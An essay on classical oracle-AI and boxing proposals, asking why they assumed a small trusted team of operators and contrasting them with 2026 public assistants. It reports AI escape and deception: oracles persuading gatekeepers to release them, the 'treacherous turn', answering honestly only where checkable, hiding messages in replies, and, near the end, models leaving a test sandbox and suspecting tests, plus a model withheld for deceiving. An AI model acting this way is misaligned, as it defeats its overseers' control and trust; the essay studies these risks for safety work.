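# Why classical oracle AI proposals assumed a small, trusted team of operators

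## Oracle AI, boxing and the people called operators

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system meant to affect the world only by answering questions. The idea took shape between the early 1990s and the late 2010s in the literature on superintelligence, meaning machines that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. It was one way to get some use out of such a machine without giving it the freedom to act. Writers on the subject pictured a single computer, cut off from the outside world, and a few members of the project that built it, who would type in questions and read the answers. Question-answering AI has since become a consumer product, and anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The early writers had reasons for keeping the group small, some of which they never stated. Judging those reasons requires knowing what they meant by an oracle, the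 box around it and the person asking.

### Oracles and boxes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest the name "oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early discussion took place. (In computer science, an "oracle" is an imaginary black box that solves a decision problem instantly.) The standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle by its behaviour, as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, makes confinement part of the definition, describing an oracle as "a confined AI with no physical manipulators", which people can reach only through text messages.

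The two definitions differ, because a system could meet the 2012 one without being confined at all. In practice, writers treated them as the same. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, notes that some people equate the study of oracles with the study of boxed oracles.

Boxing means constructing an AI's environment to minimise its interaction with the outside world, according to a definition on the EA Forum. Armstrong compares it to putting a human being in solitary confinement. Some of the restrictions he lists are physical, such as giving the machine no moving parts to control, or keeping it in a shielded cage or a concrete bunker. Others limit information. For instance, the staff might allow the oracle only three replies, "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

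Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, gave the best-known argument for why a machine that only answers questions might need to be confined. To answer well, the system has to decide what to find out, how to sift it and how to improve its own reasoning, and all of that is work directed at a goal. The LessWrong entry adds that a system with the goal of holding correct beliefs could do better with more computing power and other resources, and so would have a reason to acquire them. If that is right, knowing that a system only answers questions tells us little about how it works inside. The argument is disputed and may not hold for every design. The same entry describes a "predictor", which takes in a body of data and returns probabilities for what comes next, close to what a language model fundamentally does. Predictors are classed as systems without goals, though dangers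 are still listed for them.

Armstrong grants that an oracle is dangerous but still recommends it over an autonomous AI. He argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would have to write its own values into the machine. All of them could agree on a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. He thinks the oracle is much easier to build because nobody has to specify a whole scheme of values. The argument is good as far as the machine's conduct goes, but it doesn't address what the libertarians or the communists would then ask the oracle, and Armstrong concedes that an oracle's owners could use it selfishly or destructively.

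Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets oracles beside three other types of AI, or "castes", which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarizes for an online reading group. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly pursuing long-range objectives. A tool is not an agent, although one participant in *Superintelligence 16*, the following week's discussion, took Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal. Bostrom holds that each caste could roughly imitate the others, so they differ in how people keep control rather than in what the machine could ultimately do.

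### The machine that the 2012 authors assume

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how anyone would build an oracle AI, so they specified only a few of its features. The AI runs on one physically bounded machine, so it has a definite location and a boundary to guard. Its keepers can shut it down without destroying its contents and reset it to an earlier state. Its background knowledge is in a separate read-only store, which they can connect or remove.

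Armstrong explains in the companion paper that resetting the machine after every run prevents certain kinds of long-term plan from forming. A detachable store lets the staff decide how much information the oracle can draw on for a given question. Each of these features assumes that somebody is next to the machine. Because the oracle is one computer behind one boundary, anyone who wants to ask it a question has to get past the boundary or have somebody inside ask for them. The architecture therefore limits the number of questioners even without a separate argument for doing so.

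Armstrong counts the ease of copying software among the advantages an AI would have over a brain, but the oracle design makes no use of it. Companies that sell assistants depend on it. They run many copies of one trained model at the same time, in data centres, for customers who never see the hardware, and they connect those copies to web search and the customers' own files. Part of the oracle's reset remains, because a new conversation starts from the same trained parameters as the last one, though some products also store notes about the user.

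### Four jobs under one name

The early texts use "operator" loosely. A set of reading notes on Bostrom's chapter, *From Superinelligence*, lists among an oracle's weak points its "limited protection against foolish use by operator", where the operator is plainly the person asking. Elsewhere the same sort of person guards the door. It helps to separate four jobs:

- choosing the questions;
- reading the answers, and so being the person whom an answer informs, misleads or persuades;
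- controlling the machine, which covers running it, resetting it, and settling what it may draw on and in what form it may reply;
- deciding on release, that is, whether the system may leave its confinement and whether more people may use it. A person considered in this capacity is a gatekeeper.

In the classical picture, the same few people do all four jobs. The clearest sign of this is Armstrong's use of "we" for the people who exchange text messages with the oracle, give it information with every question, check a sample of its answers, and should look for "the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find". Sometimes "we" means the project and sometimes humanity. He doesn't need to mark the change, because everyone who asks questions in this design also belongs to the side that controls the switch. The 2012 paper gives some advice on which questions to ask and what kind of people should ask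 them, but that advice is for this same group about its own conduct.

With a public assistant, the jobs are split between customers, who choose the questions and read the answers, and company staff, who control the machine and decide on release.

Suppose the question is whether a migraine drug can disturb the heart's rhythm. In the classical setting, a member of the project frames it, perhaps after debating with colleagues whether it deserves the oracle's time. The staff attach the medical part of the knowledge store and restrict the reply to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The oracle returns "yes". The staff read the answer but don't have to believe it. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that the staff could solve themselves given enough time, and then checking a random selection of the answers. They must choose the selection after the oracle has replied, because an oracle that could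 work out which answers would be checked might answer those questions differently. He thinks that exhaustively checking a thousand answers would give the staff a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. They reset the machine, then decide whether to inform the manufacturer or the regulator. A patient who takes the drug may hear about the risk from her doctor, or not at all.

The procedure is slow. Grace observed that machines that wait for human instruction and consent might be unable to compete with more autonomous ones because of the labour and delay involved.

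In the public setting the patient types the question herself, along with her age, her other medicines and the flutter she felt that afternoon. Nobody at the company chose the question, and nobody there reads the answer before she does. The staff did decide which model she gets. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was making GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free accounts and lifting the limit on their text conversations. She has a little control too, through a "Think" button that makes the model spend longer on a hard question.

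OpenAI does check accuracy in this setting, but in bulk and before the patient asks anything. By its internal measurements, Luna makes 62 per cent fewer factual errors than an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant. For the version that subscribers use, the share of responses containing a factual error fell by about 68 per cent on complex financial, medical and legal queries. These figures come from the seller and only compare the new model with its predecessor, so the patient cannot learn from them how often the new one is wrong. The method still resembles Armstrong's, which tests a sample of answers to infer how far to trust the rest. But the staff in his proposal can wait for the sample results before acting on any answer, whereas the patient gets hers in seconds, may stop taking her tablets because of it, and bears the consequences if it is wrong.

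She also has no say over release. OpenAI dropped the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which relayed the *Wall Street Journal*, the model strayed from its instructions too often, tended to deceive and did not always disclose the steps it was taking. The company made that decision, as a classical gatekeeper would have, but the public was waiting for the product.

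Another difference is that public assistants are no longer pure oracles. Since September 2026 OpenAI has sold personal agents called dots, which are always on and act without a prompt, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). They watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites on a remote computer and, with permission, log in to the user's accounts. They can also make payments, each of which the user confirms. In Bostrom's terms these agents are genies, and acting without a prompt brings them closer to sovereigns. The split between customers and staff remains, since customers give the instructions and OpenAI decides which subscription plans and countries get the agents.

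### How many people now ask

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). At a press briefing on 2 December the company put the number at more than 1.2 billion, and Mediasat adds that over 100 million of them pay, counting both consumer and business plans. According to the company's earlier disclosures, collected in a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

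Rivals have user counts of the same order. TVN24 reports about a billion users each for Google's Gemini app and Meta AI, but warns that these are monthly counts and can't be compared directly with a weekly one. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and a "user" is probably closer to an account than to a person.

Even so, the number of users changes the problem. A project can interview everyone who will use its oracle. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users meant serious harm, that would be 1,200 people every week, and the company would have met none of them. Most of its products require only a completed sign-up form or a working payment card, though developers do check who the customer is before granting access to a few of the strongest models of 2026.

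### The capability condition

The classical authors thought only some question-answering machines need to be confined. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom limit their argument to systems of human-equivalent intelligence or beyond, and set weaker ones aside as "unlikely to pose much of a threat". Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as an oracle, superintelligent within its narrow field, and a reader of Grace's post proposed Google's search engine as another, but neither of these tools needs a gatekeeper.

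The chatbots that first brought question-answering AI to the public, in 2022 and 2023, fell well short of this condition, so the classical advice did not cover them. Selling them to anyone did not violate that advice, and the fact that the public used them for years without catastrophe is weak evidence against it.

It is much harder to say whether the condition covers the assistants of late 2026. Armstrong did not really believe that an AI would improve evenly across every ability until it passed us, though the single threshold "human-equivalent" suggests this. He doubted that "human level intelligence" means anything for an AI, whose mind might be wholly alien, and he expected a system with human-level social skills to be far ahead of people in science and engineering. If abilities arrive that unevenly, a model can meet the condition in one field and fall far short of it in another, so it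 makes sense to apply the condition field by field. The 2012 wording does not provide for this.

A team that had set out to build a superintelligence would expect to reach the threshold and would have the box ready. The staff of a company with a public assistant have to judge from their own tests whether a product that customers already use has reached it, and they can put a stronger model behind the same chat window from one week to the next. Free users of ChatGPT got GPT-5.6 Luna this way, as their new default.

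## What the early proposals say about who may ask, and what they take for granted

Between 1993 and 2016, most of the classical writers on oracle AI discussed at length what the machine might do, but said little about how many people would question it, how a project should choose them or what duties they would have. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom went into the most detail, in 2012, and their advice would involve many more people than a small, sealed team.

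### Masters, programmers and "we"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued against confinement in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He credited the idea to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine a superhuman machine, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with only limited contact with "masters" who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with helpful advice that also happened to set them free. He doesn't say how many masters there are, what qualifies them or what their duties are. His argument depends only on the masters being slow, and adding more of them wouldn't make them think faster.

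In Yudkowsky's version, the operators are the people who wrote the code. In 2002 he set out to answer the suggestion that a project could seal the hardware and leave one channel open to the original programmers until they judged the system safe. In his AI-box experiment, each volunteer played a lone gatekeeper and Yudkowsky played the AI. *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) still calls the people at the other end of the channel "the programmers" and doesn't mention how many there are or how they were chosen.

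Suppose the project gives the system the goal of affecting the world only by answering the programmers' questions in the way they meant them. Yudkowsky objects that "a programmer's question" and "what the programmer meant" are not natural categories, so the project would first have to define both for the machine. A lock on the door is a cruder way to limit who may ask, but it is far easier to specify.

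His second remark is about competence. He is uneasy about people exercising detailed control over powers that no human could have invented, and he compares them with politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could not have built. He doesn't think handing political power to physicists would be an improvement. So a programmer's skill gives her an obvious reason to be present, but on this view it doesn't make her fit to use the oracle's output.

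The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), proposed that researchers first develop advanced AI in simulated worlds and limit what passes in and out. He recognized that a perfectly "leakproof" arrangement would be useless because somebody has to look at the results, but he refers to the observers only as "we". Bostrom later argued in *Superintelligence* that any measurement a person takes from outside, even of the machine's memory use or power consumption, is information leaving the box. By that standard, a technician who only reads the meters has had contact with the system, so more people need watching than have permission to ask it questions.

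In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Chalmers's proposal into a problem in computer security. His protocol restricts which questions people may ask and how freely the system may reply. Like earlier authors, he concentrates on the channel between the people and the system, and he seems to assume without argument that only a few people will use it.

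### The rules of 2012

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treat the people who talk to the oracle as the weakest point, because physical confinement does not protect someone who has to read what the machine writes. They therefore give rules for the humans as well as for the machine.

Questions should be narrow and specific, and nobody should hold long, undirected conversations with the oracle. If an operator asks whether the migraine drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, a cardiologist can check the answer. If she asks what to do about migraine in general, the oracle could give thousands of replies, and in choosing one it would also be choosing which drugs, patients and companies get attention. A long conversation is worse, because each answer suggests the next question, until the operator can't be sure she chose the subject herself.

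Bostrom took the same idea further in 2014. In one design he considers, the staff load a single question into memory before the program starts, and the oracle's only goal is to answer it and stop. They reset the machine before asking another question, so there is no conversation. His reason is that an oracle that aimed to be accurate across all the questions it would ever receive would have an incentive to manipulate people into asking easier ones.

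The 2012 paper also recommends having many independent experts check the oracle's answers. Their independence matters as much as their number. If twenty cardiologists discuss an answer before judging it, one persuasive colleague can sway the rest, and the project then has one opinion instead of twenty. Armstrong applies similar reasoning to machines in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. The staff would put the same question to several slightly different oracles that can't communicate, so a lie would succeed only if all of them told the same lie.

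Even experts cannot check some answers, however. Testing a random sample of answers tells the staff something about the rest, but Bostrom points out that a dishonest oracle might answer truthfully only where it believes people could verify the reply. A larger panel doesn't solve this problem. It would make the project safer on drug chemistry, say, than on whether a new treaty will hold for thirty years, and a government might most want an oracle for questions of the second kind.

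One proposal would have the project publish its list of questions in advance. Outsiders could then object before the oracle answers, and it would be harder for an operator to slip in a question of her own or one suggested by the last answer. Publication is also slow, because every follow-up question has to wait for the next list. This fits badly with another classical precaution. Armstrong wants to restrict the oracle to a few possible replies, which makes each answer safer but means that the staff need more follow-up questions. He concedes that a more detailed reply, such as a probability to three significant figures, might be worth the extra risk because it saves some of them.

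The other proposal is a vote that passes only with nine-tenths approval. A faction that wanted to use the oracle for its own ends would have to win over almost everyone, but any group slightly larger than a tenth could block a question. Among ten voters, two refusals are enough, and among a hundred, eleven. Blocking a question leaves the world as it was, which does little harm if nobody else is close to building an oracle and more if a rival is.

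A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 15* compared shared control of an AI to a nuclear launch that needs several people to act in unison, and asked how anyone could know that all the keyholders were honest. The nine-tenths rule is a fairly good answer, because any two honest members in a group of ten can stop a bad motion. It is a much poorer answer if the oracle's earlier replies have persuaded all ten of the same falsehood, since they will then vote the same way.

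Together these rules divide up the jobs that the classical picture usually gives to one team. A few people can still question and control the machine, but outsiders can scrutinize the choice of questions, and a panel of experts who never need to go near the machine checks the answers. Nobody, including the operators, may ask whatever they like. This is closer to how an observatory allots telescope time than to how a research group uses a private source of knowledge. It's a pity that later writers adopted the idea of the box much more eagerly than the procedures.

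### The least corruptible gatekeeper

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers it an incomplete plan to box the oracle and appoint the least corruptible gatekeeper, because a project can add many other controls.

He doesn't say how many gatekeepers there should be or how to test whether they can be corrupted. He probably didn't expect much from such a test, since he thinks even altruistic people could be swayed by a machine that can offer a world without poverty or disease. The duties he mentions are refusing to release the system and, in the most elaborate version of the box, setting off the explosives packed around it, for which he wants someone "willing". He regards physical confinement as well understood and expects the largest gains to come from work on the oracle's motivations. Those priorities are reasonable if researchers can shape the motivations, and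 they partly explain why he says so little about the staff.

In Bostrom's account, the programmers are the gatekeepers while the system is under development, and the owner might take over that role once it is in operation. He discusses recruitment separately, as part of what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one person (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. Bostrom sees two such problems in building a superintelligence, one between the project and the machine and the other between the project's sponsor and its staff. He thinks ordinary management can deal with the second through background checks on key personnel, good version control for the software, and several independent monitors and auditors.

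Those measures require more staff and make selection harder, and in Bostrom's view they hinder creative and critical thinking. A project with a tight budget, or one that believes it is in a close race, may skimp on them. Guarding against an untrustworthy team therefore means adding people whose only job is to watch the others. Bostrom allows the sponsor to be anything from a single individual to humanity as a whole, and his argument is the same in each case. The background checks are meant to protect the sponsor's wishes, whatever those are.

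Once the oracle works, the operators' main duty is restraint. Bostrom thinks people could make good use of an oracle they distrust, for example by asking it to find a flaw in a proposed AI design and explain it in twenty words or less. But he thinks they shouldn't ask too many such questions or take in too many details of the answers, because every message gives the oracle a chance to manipulate them.

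He adds that a great deal could depend on the protocol for deciding which questions the operators ask, in what order, and how they report and spread the answers, but he doesn't write that protocol. In a note he imagines an oracle that accepts questions only from a designated authority, and remarks that someone could still corrupt or blackmail the authority. Elsewhere he suggests building the oracle to refuse any question if it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences. Unlike the other safeguards, this rule doesn't depend on who is asking, so in principle it could protect a system open to strangers. But it relies on the judgement of the same machine that the other safeguards are meant to guard against.

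In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy survey ways to build a container for testing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a human being's. They expect prudent early research teams to test such a system thoroughly before using it. The people they consider are the developers and operators, whom the system might talk into doing something dangerous. Their arguments, if accepted, give a strong reason to keep outsiders away during testing, but don't settle who may use a system that has passed.

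### Limits with an argument and limits without one

Armstrong gives reasons for two of the classical restrictions, limits on the number of questions and on the form of the answers. More answers, and more possible replies to each question, give the oracle more opportunity to pass on a hidden message. Questions also give the oracle information, and he thinks people couldn't know how much, because a superintelligence would learn far more from a question than they would. These arguments concern the total amount of information exchanged, so ten people asking one question each would be no worse than one person asking ten. Still, a rule that keeps the total very low would let only a few people ask questions.

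Bostrom argues against widening access to a superintelligence gradually. Developers of other technologies test them in the laboratory or in small field studies, then release them gradually and stop if trouble appears. Good behaviour in the trial is some evidence of good behaviour later. He thinks this inference breaks down for a superintelligence, because a system able to plan strategically could behave well in the trial in order to get out of it, then act on its real goals. He calls that reversal the "treacherous turn". If he is right, a year of harmless answers to a hundred testers is poor evidence that a million customers will be safe. The argument depends on the system being able to plan in this way, and a trial of a system that can't is as informative as a trial of any other technology.

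Three further features of the classical picture have no such defence, at least in the passages on oracles. The first is that there is only one machine and that it is expensive. Armstrong would build extra oracles only to check one another, and Bostrom would do the same, showing people an answer only when all the machines agree. Neither discusses the cost of running another copy for somebody new, although that largely determines how expensive it is to add a second questioner. Bostrom mentions budgets mainly as a reason why a project might neglect its safeguards.

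The second assumption is that the builders have a sponsor and no customers. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarized Bostrom's chapter on control for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, states this more plainly than Bostrom does. He writes that the first project will presumably involve wealthy backers, perhaps governments, who hire a group of AI engineers. He gives no reason for this, and in 2014 it may not have seemed to need one. A sponsor of that kind wants results and can wait while the staff check them. About the closest the discussion of boxing comes to commercial pressure is Danaher's remark that confinement makes the system less useful, and that some sponsors and developers may not accept the loss.

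In his one remark about the world beyond the laboratory, Armstrong warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy or to society that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. So he could imagine millions of people relying on its answers, but he doesn't consider whether they would be content to let someone else ask the questions.

Armstrong was not alone in his loose use of "we". A political scientist commenting on *Superintelligence 13* (2014), Grace's notes on Bostrom's control methods, was struck by how many participants wrote "we", "us" and "our". The commenter objected that politics always includes "them" too, and that even a single country has several security agencies that compete for funding and keep secrets from one another, some less careful than others. The complaint was about a discussion thread, but it applies equally to Chalmers's observers and Armstrong's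 staff. If "we" covers a dozen rival groups, somebody has to decide which of them may ask questions, and the classical authors mostly didn't notice that they had left this out.

The third assumption is that the great increase in capability comes suddenly. Bostrom insists that a project must have its controls in place before its system becomes superintelligent, and must get them right in the very first system to do so. He argues for a rapid takeoff elsewhere in the book, but the chapter on oracles uses that conclusion without defending it again. Armstrong is more cautious. He accepts that a mind running a thousand times faster than ours would have great advantages, but says it's by no means obvious that the speed of researchers' thinking sets the pace of progress in hardware. He takes no position on how likely superintelligence is.

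Both proposals are designed for a superintelligence, and neither plans for the useful, widely wanted systems that gradual progress would produce first. A project that goes from nothing to superintelligence in a few weeks can limit who may ask it questions without taking the system away from existing users.

### Software that anyone can use

Some people at the time rejected the idea of the sealed room altogether. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued, among other criticisms, that researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky worked had overlooked the most ordinary kind of software. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to take another. Karnofsky called this a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent", which would work out the best action in the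 same way and then carry it out. He thought a very capable tool could give people most of what they wanted from advanced AI and show them its reasoning and alternatives to review.

The user in Karnofsky's example is an ordinary driver. Nobody vets her before she opens a map or publishes a list of her planned journeys. She is safe because she can judge the route herself and nothing happens until she turns the wheel. If Karnofsky was right that advanced AI could work like this, it would not need a small group of trusted operators.

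Yudkowsky replied the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a route is easy to judge because the driver cares about little more than the time it takes. A plan for curing a disease or running an economy has far more consequences than anyone could read, so the system has to choose which ones to display, and to choose well it must already know what its user cares about. He had raised the same worry about oracles in *Dreams of Friendliness*, asking whether the machine would care enough about the consequences of its answers to warn people if something of value was at stake. Grace makes a related point in *Superintelligence 15* about systems that preview their plans before acting. If the machine is wrong about a person's values and doesn't know where it is wrong, it won't know which detail to point out to her.

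The disagreement depends on whether the person asking can check the answer. Karnofsky's case is strong for maps and anything else where an ordinary user can spot a bad answer. It weakens as answers get harder to judge, and an expert panel like the one proposed in 2012 is one way to delay the point at which nobody can judge them. Up to that point, his argument and the classical one are compatible because they are about different questions.

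Bostrom took up the tool proposal in 2014, giving a flight control system and a virtual assistant as examples of the software its supporters had in mind. He argues that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and that we survive the failures because the software can't do very much. Its safety record is therefore no guide to a much more capable system. He cites software connected to very powerful equipment as a possible exception. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American missile strike, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Bostrom uses the case to show what a malfunction can lead to. It also shows how much can depend on who reads the output, which Karnofsky's example leaves out.

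Bostrom's second objection was economic. Nobody could write a special program for every task in a modern economy, and by the time they had finished, the tasks would have changed. Software that learns new tasks for itself would always have a great advantage, and he thought this ability amounted to general intelligence.

Drexler, whose confinement proposal Vinge had rejected a quarter of a century earlier, answered this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. Developing new services is itself a task that AI systems can take over, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything people wanted, at a superhuman level, without any one system being a general agent with plans of its own. On this view there is no single machine to put in a box and no moment when a project switches it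 on. The services also have customers, whom the classical proposals left out.

The assistants now on sale resemble Karnofsky's and Drexler's predictions in that a customer asks, reads the reply and is free to ignore it. But one general model handles translation, medicine and computer code, and OpenAI's personal agents carry out plans as well as displaying them, which makes the resemblance only partial. Drexler listed giving more power to bad actors among the risks of AI services. That is much less of a worry for a project that has interviewed everyone allowed to ask questions, though someone it hired could still be a bad actor.

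## Containing the hazard by limiting who receives the answers

Armstrong claims that rival groups could all agree on one safe oracle. He puts this more bluntly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, writing that "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant for safe OAI" (his abbreviation for oracle AI). But the difference does matter once someone takes an answer outside the controlled setting.

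An oracle project has two hazards to contain. The machine might act outside its box, or it might give a true answer that does harm in the wrong hands. Isolation addresses the first hazard. Armstrong thinks a well-designed physical box would leave the oracle no way out except persuading the people who talk to it. But isolation doesn't contain a harmful true answer, because the people allowed to hear it can take that knowledge outside. Honesty doesn't help either. If the staff ask which common medicines make the migraine drug dangerous to the heart, an honest oracle gives them a correct list, which a doctor would use to protect her patients but a poisoner could use to harm someone.

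Armstrong acknowledges in half a sentence that an oracle's answers "might in themselves be dangerous", citing Bostrom, and then discusses how to box the machine.

### True answers that do harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". It leaves out false information because people already understand how lies can hurt them. Several of the types of hazard it distinguishes apply to an oracle, and they create problems for some of the precautions that Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg recommended a year later.

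A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" is a poor source of them. An idea hazard doesn't require such details. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make it likelier that someone else will succeed in building it. A single "yes" from a trusted oracle could do the same. Restricting the form of the reply makes it harder for the oracle to smuggle out a message, but a one-word answer may itself be dangerous.

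There is also what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent possibility raises the risk even when the facts are already published. Someone who wants to do damage has countless ways to try, and pointing out the best ones saves them a long search. The 2012 proposal that a project publish its questions in advance would create this hazard, because a public list of what a government most wants to ask about its own weaknesses would interest its enemies, whatever the oracle answered.

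Bostrom's 2011 paper separately describes two hazards that an oracle poses, though he doesn't frame them that way. The first, which he calls "artificial intelligence hazard," is that a superintelligence could persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. The second is that an information system could work exactly as its designers specified and thereby serve a harmful purpose. His example is a government database on its citizens. Even people who trust the present government may fear the next one, which will inherit the data. An oracle that works as designed also fits that description, and a project could pass it on in the same way.

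Bostrom's paper catalogues ways in which knowledge can cause harm, but he declines to draw a policy from it. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, because the benefits of the information are so much greater. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

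### The case for few recipients

An argument for narrow access needs three premises: that some of the oracle's answers are dangerous, that potential recipients differ in what they would do with them, and that nobody can take an answer back once it has spread. If all three hold, a project has to decide who will receive an answer before the oracle gives it, and each additional recipient adds some risk. The oracle papers come close to this argument but never lay it out, so any statement of it is partly a reconstruction.

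If the staff could reliably sort dangerous answers from harmless ones, they could give the harmless ones to anybody. Restricting access to every answer therefore makes sense only if they can't, or don't trust themselves to. That seems a fair assumption for a superintelligence, since its answers might have uses that its questioners fail to see.

The second premise holds even if nobody means harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help people who want to build a defence, but it might equally help people who want a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows.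 He means well, but he is the most optimistic member of a group in which any one person can act for all.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

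The mathematics is short. Suppose that each of n people who know a secret has a probability p of letting it out. The chance that a given person keeps it is 1 − p. If the n people act independently, the chance that they all keep it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one leak is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the 2016 paper, p covers only the chance that a well-meaning person overestimates a harmful initiative enough to think it beneficial. If the initiative is moderately harmful and the typical error is as large as the harm, p is about 16 per cent, and a group of four has roughly an even chance of going ahead by mistake. For an oracle's answers, p can reasonably also cover malice, carelessness, bribery and a stolen laptop, without any change to the formula.

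| People who know the answer | Chance of a leak if each has a 0.1% chance | Chance of a leak if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not with the 69th person. Careful recruitment helps, but if a project makes its people ten times more reliable, it can have only about ten times as many of them for the same risk. To be as safe with a thousand recipients as with five at 1 per cent, it would need people with a one in 20,000 chance of leaking, and no interview can establish that someone is that reliable.

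The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows p for any real team. Assuming independence understates the risk for some groups and overstates it for others, because colleagues who attend the same briefings may all be discreet or all be careless. A project presumably hires its most trusted people first, so p probably rises with n. The risk also grows over time. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a single year, five people have a nearly 40 per cent chance of a leak within ten years.

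Limiting who receives the oracle's answers conflicts with the 2012 advice to have many independent experts check them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their result is the reverse side of the jury theorem of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. The theorem says that the average judgement of a large group tends towards the truth if its members are better than chance and err independently. But as the group grows, its most extreme judgement moves further from the truth. A panel of a hundred cardiologists would be very good at checking an answer but bad at keeping it secret, so a project would have to know before convening the panel whether the answer needed checking or secrecy.

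The 2016 paper offers remedies that suit a small team. Members can pool their reasoning, abide by a majority vote, or each demand a higher expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, the right threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, measured in units of the typical error in their estimates. To vote, members must be able to find one another and be willing to defer to the result. To set the threshold, they must know roughly how many others are in the same position. Ten operators working together meet these conditions, unlike a billion strangers.

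*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also raises the best objection to its own principle, which is that it's unclear whether more conformity would have made the world better off in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the people with clearance to read them. An essay on the forum GreaterWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. The paper's reply is that we may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. For an oracle, the kind of secret matters more. Ellsberg's disclosure did good because the public could use it to judge a government. The public has little use for a method of making a pathogen, so the historical record of whistleblowing is weak evidence for spreading one. The argument for few recipients is weakest when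 an answer shows that the project's own sponsor lied.

### From screening people to screening topics

Isolation ended with the move to public products, since assistants now search the web and act in their users' accounts. The box remains only as the sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a model carries out a particular task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This is an improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested more often than other recent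 Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

A public developer can't contain harmful true answers by limiting who receives them, as the classical project would have done. If only one person in a billion would seriously misuse a particular answer, the formula gives about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would do so. No sign-up form would lower that chance much. Because the business determines the number of users, the developer has to reduce the risk through the answers themselves.

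The classical proposals screened people and then let the chosen few ask widely. Public assistants are open to nearly everyone, and their developers restrict topics instead. They use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that check the exchange and stop it if it falls into a forbidden category.

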